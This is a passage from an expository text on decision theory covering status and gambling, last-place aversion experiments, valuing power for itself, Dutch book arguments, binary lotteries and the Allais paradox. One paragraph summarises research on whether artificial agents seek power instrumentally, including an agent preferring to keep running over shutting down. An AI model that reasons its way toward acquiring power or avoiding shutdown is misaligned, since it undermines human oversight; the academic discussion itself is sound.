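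### How concern for rank bends the curve

The economist Arthur Robson derived a similar curve from a concern for rank. In *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk* (1990), he supposes that everyone has the same utility function, which depends on wealth and on the share of the population that is poorer. In his simplest version, the utility of having wealth w is

V(w) = u(w) + γF(w),

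where u is an ordinary concave curve, F(w) is the share of people with less than w, and γ measures how much a person cares about rank. Taking the second derivative gives

V″(w) = u″(w) + γf′(w),

where f(w) is the density of the population at wealth w, or how crowded that level is. The first term is always negative. The second is positive wherever the crowd grows thicker as wealth rises. If γ is large enough, it outweighs the first term there, and the curve is convex. A person in this position overtakes more people by winning a bet than she lets past by losing it.

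In a hypothetical town of 100 households, anyone may bet £10,000 on a fair coin. A person's utility is u, the square root of their wealth in thousands of pounds, plus 0.02 for each poorer household.

| Wealth | Households | Poorer households | Average number poorer after the bet | Change in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| £20,000 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | −0.10 |
| £30,000 | 35 | 15 | 27.5 | +0.17 |
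| £40,000 | 25 | 50 | 45 | −0.15 |
| £50,000 | 15 | 75 | 70 | −0.14 |
| £60,000 | 10 | 90 | – | – |

A household with £20,000 would improve its rank on average by betting, but not enough to make up for the risk to its money. A household with £30,000 should bet, because winning would lift it past the largest group in town. Households with £40,000 or £50,000 have already passed that group and should refuse. This is the pattern Friedman and Savage assumed, although every household has a concave curve for money itself.

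If everybody's wealth and the size of the bet doubled, the same households would still want to gamble, so economic growth no longer undermines the explanation. In Robson's simple model, only people below the peak of the wealth distribution can want fair bets. He cites data suggesting that poorer people spend a larger fraction of their wealth on lotteries, which gives this some support. The published version, *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk* (1992), adds that a stable distribution of wealth may include a middle class, which Friedman's argument seemed to rule out.

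Rank differs from wealth in another way, since nobody can rise without passing someone else. A gambler ignores the harm her success does to the people she passes, and also the benefit to others if she falls. A household with £30,000 gains 12.5 places on average by betting, and others lose those places. For a household with £40,000 it is the other way round. Robson works out taxes and subsidies that would correct for this, and finds that they tend to tax poorer people's fair bets and subsidise richer people's. (A colleague, Ted Bergstrom, suggested that this might be why universities have departments of finance rather than departments of bingo.)

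Ray and Robson drop the assumption that wealth has a particular distribution. In their model, families save and invest with diminishing returns, so poorer families would catch up with richer ones if nobody gambled. But if everyone had nearly the same wealth, a tiny gain would move a person ahead of almost everyone else, so people would start to gamble. In the long run, every family begins each generation with the same wealth and then takes risks that make wealth unequal again. These risks include careers and business ventures as well as lotteries.

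This argument is ingenious, but it implies that people gamble more when they are more equal, and the evidence seems to suggest the opposite. Armin Falk and colleagues found in 2015 that people take more risks in countries with more inequality. More and less equal countries also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of status, but it doesn't support the model.

### Last place

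Robson assumes that people care about rank, and in his simplest version each place counts equally. Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2013), in *Last-Place Aversion*, tested whether people mind being last more than being in any other place. They put 84 people into groups of six and gave the members of each group different sums, from $1.75 to $3.00 in steps of 25 cents. A computer assigned these sums at random, and everybody could see them. Each player then chose between a sure 13 cents and a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of winning 50 cents and a 25 per cent chance of losing $1. The lottery is worth 12.5 cents on average, almost the same as the sure payment. These were the players' possible balances:

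| Place | Start | After the sure payment | After winning | After losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $3.00 | $3.13 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| 2nd | $2.75 | $2.88 | $3.25 | $1.75 |
| 3rd | $2.50 | $2.63 | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| 4th | $2.25 | $2.38 | $2.75 | $1.25 |
| 5th | $2.00 | $2.13 | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| 6th | $1.75 | $1.88 | $2.25 | $0.75 |

If the others' balances stay the same, the sixth player remains last after taking the sure payment but moves up by winning the lottery. A player in third, fourth or fifth place who gambles and loses falls to last. So someone who cares a lot about not being last should gamble in sixth place and take the sure payment in third, fourth or fifth. Someone who cares only about money would probably do the reverse, because earlier experiments had found that people take more risks when they have more.

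The groups played nine rounds, with places assigned at random each time. Players chose the lottery 59 per cent of the time overall. Those in last place chose it 13.4 percentage points more often than those in the top four places, but being in fifth place made no difference. The players sat in separate booths, used screen names and received their money privately, so public embarrassment probably doesn't explain the result.

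A last-place player can rise but can't fall, so anyone who cares about rank has a reason to gamble there, even if they don't especially dislike being last. When Kuziemko and colleagues controlled for the expected change in rank, the difference shrank only to about 11 points. When they instead controlled for a steady effect of rank, it was 10 points and no longer statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that low rank matters than that last place is special.

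In another version, players kept their winnings and losses from round to round. Those in fifth and last place gambled more than the rest. But in some rounds, the last player could not catch the fifth even by winning the gamble, as long as the fifth took the sure payment. The low-ranked players did not gamble more often in those rounds. This check is useful because the players were just as poor as before but had less to gain in rank.

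The same researchers tested concern for rank without a lottery. They gave 42 players, in groups of six, sums from $1 to $6. Each player between second and fifth place had to give an extra $2, not taken from her own money, to the person just above or just below her. Giving it to the person below would put that person a dollar ahead of her. Players at all ranks gave the money to the lower-ranked of the two people they could choose 75 per cent of the time, but those in second-to-last place did so less than 60 per cent of the time. With 72 new players in groups of eight, those in second-to-last place were again the least likely to give to the person below, though the difference was smaller.

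This second result has not held up well. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, including the six-player giving game, and confirmed 11 of the results. The *Last-Place Aversion* entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications records the retest of the giving game as a failure.

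Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020), in *Last word not yet spoken*, also repeated the experiment and found no last-place aversion. They did find it when players kept the same rank from round to round, along with a general dislike of changing places with others. Perhaps people care little about a rank that a computer will soon reshuffle. But because the effect appeared only after the design changed, it needs further testing. Both groups studied gifts of money, so their results do not bear on the lottery experiment.

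In *Local inequality and own rank preferences*, Brown and Cason (2025) put 192 students in groups of eight and gave each member of a group different earnings, from $6 to $20. Each student could move money between two others, which might change her own rank but never her earnings. The students moved money about 90 per cent of the time, mostly from the highest earners to the lowest. When they played a game beforehand that one player had to lose, they made about 50 per cent more transfers that improved their own rank, and the losers made far more of these than the winners. Brown and Cason call concern for one's own rank "generally weak overall". The transfers didn't fit their assumption that this concern might be stronger near the bottom.

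On this evidence, many people care somewhat about rank, at least after someone has beaten them, but it is doubtful that they especially dread coming last. Ranks in these games lasted an hour at most, so people may care much more about their standing at work or among their neighbours.

### Wanting power for itself

People may want rank only because it helps them get something else. Kuziemko and colleagues cite a model by Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite in which people don't care about relative wealth in itself, but richer people marry better partners, so they behave as though rank entered their utility directly. People may likewise want power for itself or for what it helps them get, and we need a way to tell which.

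Suppose a mayor cares only about whether her town gets a hospital. Getting one has utility 1, and not getting one has utility 0. She believes to degree 0.7 that the town will get one if she stays in office, and to degree 0.2 if her rival replaces her. Staying therefore has an expected utility of 0.7, and leaving has 0.2. She should try hard to stay in office, even though she doesn't value office for its own sake.

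Suppose the rival now hires an excellent builder, and the mayor comes to believe to degree 0.9 that the rival would get the hospital built. She should resign, because staying in office is now worth less to her than leaving. Another mayor, who also enjoys power, might add 0.3 to the utility of any outcome in which she holds office. Staying is then worth 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 to her, compared with 0.9 for leaving, so she stays and the town has a worse chance of getting its hospital.

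Before the rival hired the builder, an observer could not have told the two mayors apart. To find out what each mayor wants, he has to change what holding office makes likely and see whether she still wants to hold it. He must also rule out the other benefits of office, such as a salary, because a mayor who wants those will also want to stay in office.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz did this in the laboratory in "The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights" (2014). A participant could keep control of a project or hand it to a partner, and whoever had control chose the project and how much effort to put into it. More effort made the project more likely to succeed. The participant first stated the lowest effort her partner would have to make for her to give up control. At that level of effort, keeping control and giving it up should be equally good to her.

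Each option amounts to a lottery over money. Suppose she has a 60 per cent chance of earning £20 if she keeps control, and will hand control to her partner only if his effort gives her at least a 70 per cent chance of the same sum. She is willing to give up to ten percentage points to stay in charge. In the real experiment the prizes differed as well as the chances, so Bartling and colleagues later showed each participant the two lotteries without the project and asked for her certainty equivalents. The lotteries also paid the partner what he would have earned, so concern for him couldn't explain a difference between those values.

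Participants had treated the two lotteries as equally good when control was at stake. If they had valued control only as a means to money, the two certainty equivalents should have matched. On average, though, they valued the lottery from giving up control about 17 per cent more than the one from keeping it, so they must have valued control itself enough to make up the difference.

This method removes the effect of risk aversion because the same person judges both lotteries. The participants' reason for paying is less clear. They may have liked being in charge or disliked depending on somebody else, and neither is quite the same as wanting power over other people.

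"Preferences for Power" (2020), by Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman, reports an experiment in which participants could accept less money in return for deciding what another person would receive. A substantial fraction did so, although this power brought them no further benefit. Pikulina and Tergiman ruled out several other explanations, including concern about how much the other person got, confusion, and a wish to signal intentions. How much participants valued the power also depended on how much discretion it gave them.

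These experiments involved small sums and power that lasted a few minutes, so we can't infer from them how much a president or a chief executive enjoys the job. But they show that some people will pay for control even when it gets them nothing else. Ramsey's theory can easily represent these people's preferences by treating "£18 and I decided" and "£18 and somebody else decided" as different outcomes.

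### How far is power useful for other goals?

Most people who want power probably want it at least partly as a means. Money and authority let a person do many different things, and more options can't hurt an expected-utility maximiser if she gets them without giving anything up and can ignore the ones she doesn't want.

But gaining power usually means giving something up. Suppose a hermit wants only a quiet life, and has a 90 per cent chance of it if he stays in his hut and a 10 per cent chance if he becomes abbot. He should refuse the post, or resign if he already has it. He maximises expected utility just as the candidate does. The expected-utility rule leads a person to seek power only if she wants it for itself or it raises her chance of getting something else she wants.

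Even someone who can use power may gain less and less from having more of it. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* defines the utility of a quantity of resources as how good an outcome an agent could reach by using it. An agent does the most valuable things first, so each further unit usually goes to something less valuable, and the utility curve is concave. This is a reason to expect diminishing marginal utility from authority as well as money. An exception is a goal that needs a fixed amount, as the candidate's did.

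The essay also imagines an agent whose desire for resources grows as it acquires them, with each extra unit doubling its utility. If it has 10 units, it should stake all of them on any chance better than 1 in 1,025 of having 20. One commenter on the essay observes that such an agent will keep gambling until it almost certainly has nothing. Another replies that it can gamble only while there is somebody to gamble with. Still, an agent with an unlimited desire for power may be unlikely to gain it unless it is lucky or has no opponents to bet against.

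Some researchers have asked whether artificial agents would seek power as a means to their goals, whatever those goals were. In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is best for most goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it should keep running in three cases out of four. But the result depends on how we count goals, and designers don't choose goals at random. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2025), J. Dmitri Gallow found that random goals would favour options that leave more choices for later, but he found no similar tendency to acquire resources. In "Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?" (2025), Tarsney sees some truth in the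 claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he doubts that the claim predicts much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. He thinks it would predict more about an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would let it achieve almost any goal.

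## Do betting arguments survive when the stakes are utilities?

Ramsey mentioned only in passing that a cunning bettor could exploit someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but many philosophers now treat this as the main argument for obeying those laws. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to a person, that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose Clara believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.6 that it won't. A bettor sells her a ticket that pays £100 if it rains for £60, because 0.6 × £100 = £60, and another for £60 that pays £100 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she has spent £120 to receive £100.

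If she believed each proposition to degree 0.4, the bettor would buy the tickets from her instead. She would collect £80 and owe £100.

Similar books can be made against someone who violates the other laws. In *Coherence*, Skyrms imagines a bookmaker who charges one ounce of gold for a ticket on the horse Stewball, one ounce for a ticket on Molly, and four ounces for a ticket that pays the same amount if either horse wins. A customer can buy the two single tickets, sell the bookmaker the third, and keep two ounces whichever horse wins. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if a person's odds obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those odds guarantees her a loss.

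### Cautious people at the betting table

The bettor's plan works only if Clara pays the full £60 for each ticket. Suppose she has £100 and values money by Bernoulli's logarithm. If she gives winning a weight of 0.6 and losing 0.4, she will pay at most about £47 for either ticket on its own. A bettor who sold her both at that price would collect £94 and pay out £100, so Clara would gain £6 despite her inconsistent beliefs.

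Caution can also make consistent beliefs look faulty, as it did for the man who would sell either of two tickets for £41, one paying £100 if the summer is wet and the other paying £100 if it is dry. If he owned both and sold them at that price, he would exchange a certain £100 for £82, which he wouldn't do if he noticed that he owned both. Selling only one would expose him to a new risk, so he would want at least £56 for it. After selling it for £56, he would sell the other for £44.

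Fear of bankruptcy has the same effect. A shopkeeper who will have to close if she loses her last £60 may refuse to stake it on rain, even if her degree of belief in rain is well above 0.6. Her refusal is therefore weak evidence of how strongly she believes it will rain.

A sure loss isn't always a mistake, either, as buying insurance shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that an inconsistent person may never meet a cunning bettor, or may refuse to bet. Alan Hájek pointed out that she may even profit, from what he calls a "Czech book". If someone *buys* the two tickets from Clara at £60 each, she makes £20 whatever the weather. So if her beliefs were faulty only because they might lose her money, whether they were faulty would depend on whom she met.

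### Ultimate values and the package principle

Ramsey already deals with part of this. He says that anyone with a definite degree of belief must be willing to bet at the same odds for any stake, "the stakes being measured in terms of ultimate values". Clara's bets should therefore be set in utility, so that she gives up 60 units for each ticket and receives 100 if it wins. These units already include her curved utility for money and any dread of bankruptcy, so neither matters any longer.

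This corrects the price of each ticket, but the argument also requires the bettor to pay the sum of those prices for both tickets. In "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986), the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that the value of a package need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Clara can say that each ticket is worth 60 to her on its own, but that the pair is worth 100 because it is certain to pay 100. She then won't pay 120 for the pair, so she avoids the loss without changing her mind about the rain.

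Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, gives a case in which the package principle fails. A man has $2. The bus home costs $1 and a cab costs $6, and he would rather take the cab. He is willing to stake $1 to win $6 on a die landing 6, and he would accept the same bet on 5. But he won't make both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk.

Suppose the cab has utility 10 for him, the bus 8 and walking 0, and each ticket costs $1 and pays $6. The table shows how much better or worse off he would be than if he didn't bet.

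| Die lands | Ticket on 5 alone | Ticket on 6 alone | Sum of those two utilities | Both tickets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| 6 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 |

Each ticket alone raises his expected utility by ⅓, but buying both lowers it by about 4.7. His degrees of belief are ⅙ that the die will land 5, ⅙ that it will land 6, and ⅓ that it will land 5 or 6, as the laws of probability require.

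### The bettor as a dramatic device

Skyrms thinks critics who argue about whether cunning bettors exist have missed Ramsey's point. Just before he mentions the bettor, Ramsey says that the choices of someone who broke the laws would depend on the form in which the options were offered, "which would be absurd". On Skyrms's reading, that is the real fault, and the bettor is only a "dramatic device" for displaying it. Armendt calls the fault *divided-mind inconsistency*, giving two different evaluations to the same thing at the same time. He doesn't claim that it is always serious, or that no reward could make it worth tolerating.

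This answers the complaints about missing bettors and refused bets. To answer Schick as well, Skyrms distinguishes two ways of combining bets. The *physical* aggregate of two bets pays out the goods of both (last column of the table). The *mathematical* aggregate is a bet whose utility in each case is the sum of the two separate utilities (the column before it). Physical aggregates can be worth less than their parts, as the example of the man with $2 shows, but the argument depends only on mathematical ones. A bet that brings him 2 units if the die lands 5 or 6 is the same bet whether he thinks of it as one bet or as the sum of two smaller ones.

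It remains to show that this combined bet is worth exactly as much as its parts put together. Skyrms derives this from two principles:

1. A bet that brings the same utility whatever happens is worth that utility.
2. If we replace each part of a mathematical aggregate with something equally good, the whole remains equally good.

The tickets on 5 and 6 are each as good as a sure gain of ⅓. Replacing both gives a sure gain of ⅔, so the combined bet must be worth ⅔.

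Skyrms finds the second principle hard to attack because payoffs in utilities can interact only by addition. That is true within each possible case, but a gain in one case can still make up for the lack of one in another. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) gives the example of Bob, who values money in proportion to its amount and thinks a certain coin is fair. He will pay only 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, because he gives more weight to the worse result. Presumably he would also pay 10 cents for a ticket on tails. By the second principle, the two tickets together should be worth 20 cents to him, even though they are certain to pay a dollar.

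Nothing is wrong with Bob's beliefs, and he understands what the tickets pay. So Skyrms's second principle forbids disliking risk in utility, which is much of what an opponent of expected utility would dispute. Armendt partly defends the principle by arguing that anyone who minds two losses together more than the sum of the two separately should also mind a doubled stake on a single bet, and should therefore have objected earlier, when Ramsey assumed that the odds stay the same for every stake. This defence covers packages worth less than their parts, but Armendt concedes that it doesn't cover packages worth more, such as Bob's pair. His own example is a person who will pay extra for one broad insurance policy rather than two narrow ones. He thinks such cases are too uncommon to spoil the Dutch book as an illustration, but risks that offset each other, like Clara's tickets on rain and dry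 weather, aren't rare.

Ramsey's formula would give Bob a degree of belief of only 0.1 in heads. To correct this, Neth starts with Ramsey's swap, which still works for Bob because both options are gambles. The swap shows that Bob's degree of belief in heads is 0.5. The observer then notes that he pays 10 cents for a dollar ticket on heads. If he also pays 10 cents for a dollar ticket on rain, his degree of belief in rain is 0.5 too.

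### An argument that never adds up bets

Skyrms has another argument, adapted from the statistician Howard Raiffa, that doesn't depend on the package principle. Suppose Clara's two tickets carry the same prize, and she finds each as good as a 0.6 chance of it. We toss a fair coin and give her the rain ticket if it lands heads and the dry ticket if it lands tails. Whichever ticket she gets is as good to her as a 0.6 chance of the prize, so the toss should be too.

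But if it rains, she wins only if the coin landed heads, and if it stays dry, she wins only if it landed tails. Her chance is ½ in either case. She has therefore valued the same option as both a 0.6 chance and a 0.5 chance, although she never held more than one ticket.

This seems a better argument than the Dutch book. Bob passes the test, since he finds either of his tickets exactly as good as a half chance of the dollar. People who dislike betting when they don't know the odds are likely to resist it. One of them might find each weather ticket only as good as a 0.4 chance of the dollar, and reply that the coin improves her position by replacing unknown odds with known ones. She would have to deny that if each result of the coin toss is worth a 0.4 chance, the toss itself must be too.

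### Is every violation an inconsistency?

Some people break the laws of probability without valuing the same thing in two ways. The laws give every necessary truth a probability of 1. Susan Vineberg's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, is a person who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because she hasn't heard of the proof. She has only one opinion about the theorem, and it may be sensible given what she knows. Armendt says that a ticket paying 1 if a tautology is true amounts to a gift of 1, so anyone who values it at less has valued the gift in two ways. This is fair when the tautology is "it will rain or it won't", but much less convincing for Fermat's theorem, because she has no way of seeing that the ticket is a gift.

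Brian Hedden found a gap that affects Clara directly. We assumed that she would pay 60 for a ticket worth 100 because 0.6 × 100 = 60. If she pays 60, she gains 40 if it rains and loses 60 if it doesn't, and she believes *each* of these to degree 0.6. By her own degrees of belief the purchase is worth

0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12,

so she should refuse it. The price at which she would break even is 50, and two tickets at 50 each cost exactly what they pay. To get the price of 60 we gave losing a weight of 0.4, which already assumes that her two degrees of belief ought to add up to 1.

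Ramsey can answer Hedden, because he defines degrees of belief by preferences. If she finds each ticket as good as a sure 60, her degree of belief in each proposition is 0.6, and the coin toss shows that these preferences conflict. But someone who thinks that beliefs exist apart from preferences can't use this defence.

David Christensen tries to remove preferences from the argument by considering a "simple agent" who values only money, and values each pound equally. If her degrees of belief break the laws of probability, they justify treating as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Christensen infers that the beliefs themselves are defective, and would be in anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the fault may lie in the combination of her beliefs with her simple preferences. This seems right, because a belief can't justify a price unless the person wants something.

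Armendt doubts that a representation theorem is any safer than the Dutch book, since its axioms must also ensure that utilities add up in the right way. He quotes a 1929 note in which Ramsey says that consistency requires the rule of mathematical expectation *if* we use probability to measure utility. Skyrms agrees that a serious critic of the Dutch book must question the theorems as well. So the Dutch book can illustrate what expected-utility theory demands, but can't give it much independent support.

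### A diamond in beeswax

People cannot pay each other directly in utility. In "Consistency in Statistical Inference and Decision" (1961), the English statistician Cedric Smith adapted an idea of Savage's to provide a practical substitute. An umpire hides a small diamond at random in a kilogram of nearly worthless beeswax and divides the wax between two players, who use it to bet with each other. After they settle their bets, the umpire melts the wax, and the player whose share contained the diamond keeps it.

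Each gram of wax gives a player a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning the diamond. If having the diamond has utility 1 for her and not having it has utility 0, then n grams have an expected utility of n/1,000. Her expected utility is therefore proportional to the amount of wax she holds, however nonlinear her utility for money is. Experimenters use lottery tickets instead of wax, and economists call this the *binary lottery procedure* because there are only two final outcomes.

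The woman with square-root utility prefers a sure £40 to an even chance of £100 or nothing, since the expected utilities are about 6.3 and 5. If she is offered the same choice in grams, the sure 40 grams give her a 4 per cent chance of the diamond, while the gamble gives her ½ × 10 per cent, or 5 per cent, so she should take the gamble.

Wax also solves the problem of packages, because only a player's total chance of the diamond matters. Suppose Clara starts with 500 grams and gives up 60 for a promise of 100 if it rains, then another 60 for a promise of 100 if it stays dry. She ends with 480 grams whatever the weather, and her chance of the diamond has fallen from 50 to 48 per cent. Each gram adds the same chance however many she holds, so she can't reply, as the man with $2 could, that the first trade made the second less attractive.

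The procedure should work even for Bob, as long as he prefers a larger overall chance of the diamond to a smaller one. He should trade as much as 50 grams for a promise of 100 if the coin lands heads, because trading exactly 50 leaves his overall chance unchanged. But he has to treat a half chance of 100 grams as equivalent to 50 grams. A player must also want the diamond equally whether or not it rains, or her bets will again mix belief with utility.

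### Do lottery tickets make people neutral to risk?

By the 1990s many experimenters were paying people in tickets for a lottery with two money prizes, assuming that this removed their risk aversion. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink tested the assumption in *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (1999) by asking participants to choose between lotteries and put a value on them, paying one group in money and another in tickets. Neither group consistently followed expected value, and the group paid in tickets departed from it significantly more. The gap grew when participants had easy access to the options' expected values, so difficulty with the arithmetic probably wasn't the whole cause.

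Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013), in *Inducing risk neutral preferences with binary lotteries*, suspected that earlier tests had tested other assumptions about behaviour along with the procedure, so they used the simplest design they could. Their participants were generally risk averse when the prizes were money, and paying them in tickets moved them significantly towards risk neutrality. The same happened when participants made several choices and the experimenters picked one for payment. This gives Smith some support, but the theory predicts that anyone who wants the prize should become completely risk neutral.

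The most recent of these studies, *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos, 2021), found no effect in either direction. It used two standard tests of risk aversion. In one, designed by Charles Holt and Susan Laury and usually run with money, a person chooses ten times between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10 to 100 per cent, and someone who goes by expected value switches to the riskier lottery when it reaches 50 per cent. Kirchkamp and colleagues replaced the money with tickets and found about the same proportion of neutral choices as in other studies at their laboratory that had paid in money. Because they compared separate studies, other differences between the groups might have hidden a small effect, but were unlikely to have hidden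 a complete change to neutrality.

These results don't refute the reasoning about the diamond. Someone who takes 40 grams over an even chance of 100 accepts a lower chance of the only thing she can win, and she would probably agree that this was a mistake if she noticed it. Participants probably treat tickets much as they treat money, with their ordinary caution. If so, an observer can't assume that their bets in tickets match their degrees of belief.

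### Asking for beliefs in return for chances

Experimenters who want to measure belief now often use a version of Smith's idea that Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed in "The Binarized Scoring Rule" (2013). A person reports a number r as her degree of belief in some proposition. If the proposition is true, she gets a prize with chance 1 − (1 − r)², and if it is false, with chance 1 − r². If her actual degree of belief is P, her overall chance is

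1 − P(1 − r)² − (1 − P)r²,

which is largest when r = P. Honesty is therefore her best policy, however she feels about risk in money. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under a similar rule that paid money directly. In "Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries" (2014), Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout also found evidence that paying in chances made utility linear when people reported their beliefs.

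David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson obtained a much less encouraging result in "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility" (2022). They told participants the odds of an event, so they could identify false reports. Participants with full information about the payment rule gave more false reports than those without it, and the false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. When participants chose directly among the pairs of chances that the rule offers, most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of the prize.

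The rule's arithmetic suggests a reason. Someone who believes a proposition to degree 0.8 and reports 0.8 has a 96 per cent chance of the prize if it is true and a 36 per cent chance if it is false. If she reports 0.7 instead, the chances are 91 and 51 per cent. Her overall chance falls only from 84 to 83 per cent, and she does much better in the worse case. A person who dislikes an unequal pair of chances may therefore prefer to report 0.7, even though both chances are for the same prize.

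An experimenter can reduce the problem by leaving out the formula and telling participants only that an honest answer gives them the best chance of winning. But participants then have to trust the experimenter, and the method comes close to asking them how strongly they believe something, which Ramsey had hoped to avoid by using bets.

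## Is dislike of risk more than diminishing marginal utility?

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Lara Buchak describes two people who would rather have $50 for certain than toss a fair coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk getting nothing. Alice's reason is about what money is worth to her, while Bob's is about the gamble as a whole. Expected-utility theory has to give both a concave utility curve because it has no other way to represent their caution.

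Bob may object that the theory misdescribes him, but on Ramsey's definition of utility, his preference for the sure $50 is enough to prove him wrong. Only several choices taken together can refute this answer.

Suppose Bob values every coin toss at the worse prize plus a quarter of the difference between the prizes. The toss for $100 is then worth $25 to him, so by Ramsey's method $25 lies halfway in utility between nothing and $100. Likewise, $6.25 lies halfway between nothing and $25, and $43.75 lies halfway between $25 and $100. On Ramsey's scale, $25 should therefore lie halfway between $6.25 and $43.75. But Bob values a toss between those two sums at only $15.63, so his choices break Ramsey's axioms and no utility curve fits them.

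Ramsey's observer can still find out how much Bob wants money by offering him only gambles that pay more on heads. Bob finds "$80 on heads, nothing on tails" exactly as good as "$50 on heads, $10 on tails", and "$110 on heads, nothing on tails" as good as "$80 on heads, $10 on tails". Both times he would give up $30 on heads for $10 on tails, so an extra $30 is worth the same to him whether it is added to $50 or to $80. Neth mentions that such comparisons can determine the utilities of people like Bob. Bob's utility for money is a straight line, so his caution must come from something else.

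### Allais's two choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous example of such preferences. He put a pair of choices to Savage in Paris in 1952, and Savage chose in a way that broke his own postulates. Savage later decided that he had made a mistake, but Allais thought the choices sensible. Mongin (2018) stresses in *The Allais Paradox* that Allais meant the example as an argument about "the rational man", not about what real people do.

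Allais's prizes were hundreds of millions of francs. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version with smaller prizes. Someone will draw one ball at random from an urn containing 80 red, 19 green and 1 blue. You choose first between A and B, and then between C and D.

| Option | Red (80) | Green (19) | Blue (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
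| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. With A or B they will probably win nothing anyway, so they accept a slightly smaller chance of winning in return for a larger prize. C guarantees them £1,000, and they don't want to give up that certainty for the chance of another £200.

No utilities for the three sums of money allow both preferences. If B has a higher expected utility than A, then

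0.81u(0) + 0.19u(1,200) > 0.8u(0) + 0.2u(1,000),

and subtracting 0.8u(0) from both sides gives

0.01u(0) + 0.19u(1,200) > 0.2u(1,000).

If C has a higher expected utility than D, then

u(1,000) > 0.01u(0) + 0.8u(1,000) + 0.19u(1,200),

and subtracting 0.8u(1,000) from both sides gives

0.2u(1,000) > 0.01u(0) + 0.19u(1,200).

The two results contradict each other. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the utility curve, so diminishing marginal utility can't explain the choices, and neither can a step or a bend anywhere in the curve. (The proof does assume that £0 is the same outcome in B and D, which *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) denies by counting what the person would have won otherwise as part of the outcome.)

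### How often do people choose this way?

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a "fragile empirical finding". The results vary widely. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 59 per cent of 75 participants chose as Allais expected. When Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller asked 401 Dutch people about imaginary prizes in the millions, 34 per cent chose as Allais expected and 16 per cent broke the theory in the opposite direction, which in the urn example would mean choosing A and D. With real prizes of up to about $28, the figures were 19 and 7 per cent. Among 74 students playing for the same small prizes, the figures were 7 and 1 per cent.

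Blavatskyy and colleagues find that Allais's pattern is more common when the prizes are large and imaginary, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter states the odds as a simple list. In the urn example, the middle prize of £1,000 is close to the top prize of £1,200. D also divides the probability very unevenly, replacing a 20 per cent chance of £1,000 with a 19 per cent chance of £1,200 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. When experimenters divide it equally between the top prize and nothing, the pattern often reverses. In one such experiment with 70 participants, 4 per cent chose Allais's way and 44 per cent the opposite way.

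McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, make the same point about the earlier experiments. On average, people whose choices fit Allais's pattern outnumbered those with the opposite pattern by 17 percentage points at his own probabilities, but trailed them by 3 points at other probabilities. In a new experiment with 2,102 participants, they found Allais's pattern near his original probabilities but a strong reverse pattern across much of the rest of the range.

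Some of these choices may also be errors. Researchers have argued about this most over another of Allais's examples. People choose between a sure $3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, and then between a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. The second pair divides both chances by four, so an expected-utility maximiser who takes the sure $3,000 must also take the 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Many people take the sure $3,000 in the first pair but the chance of $4,000 in the second. But suppose a woman slightly prefers the $3,000 option in both pairs and sometimes picks the wrong one by mistake, more often when the two are close in expected utility. The difference in expected utility is a quarter as large in the second pair, so she will pick the $4,000 option more often there, even though her preferences obey the theory.

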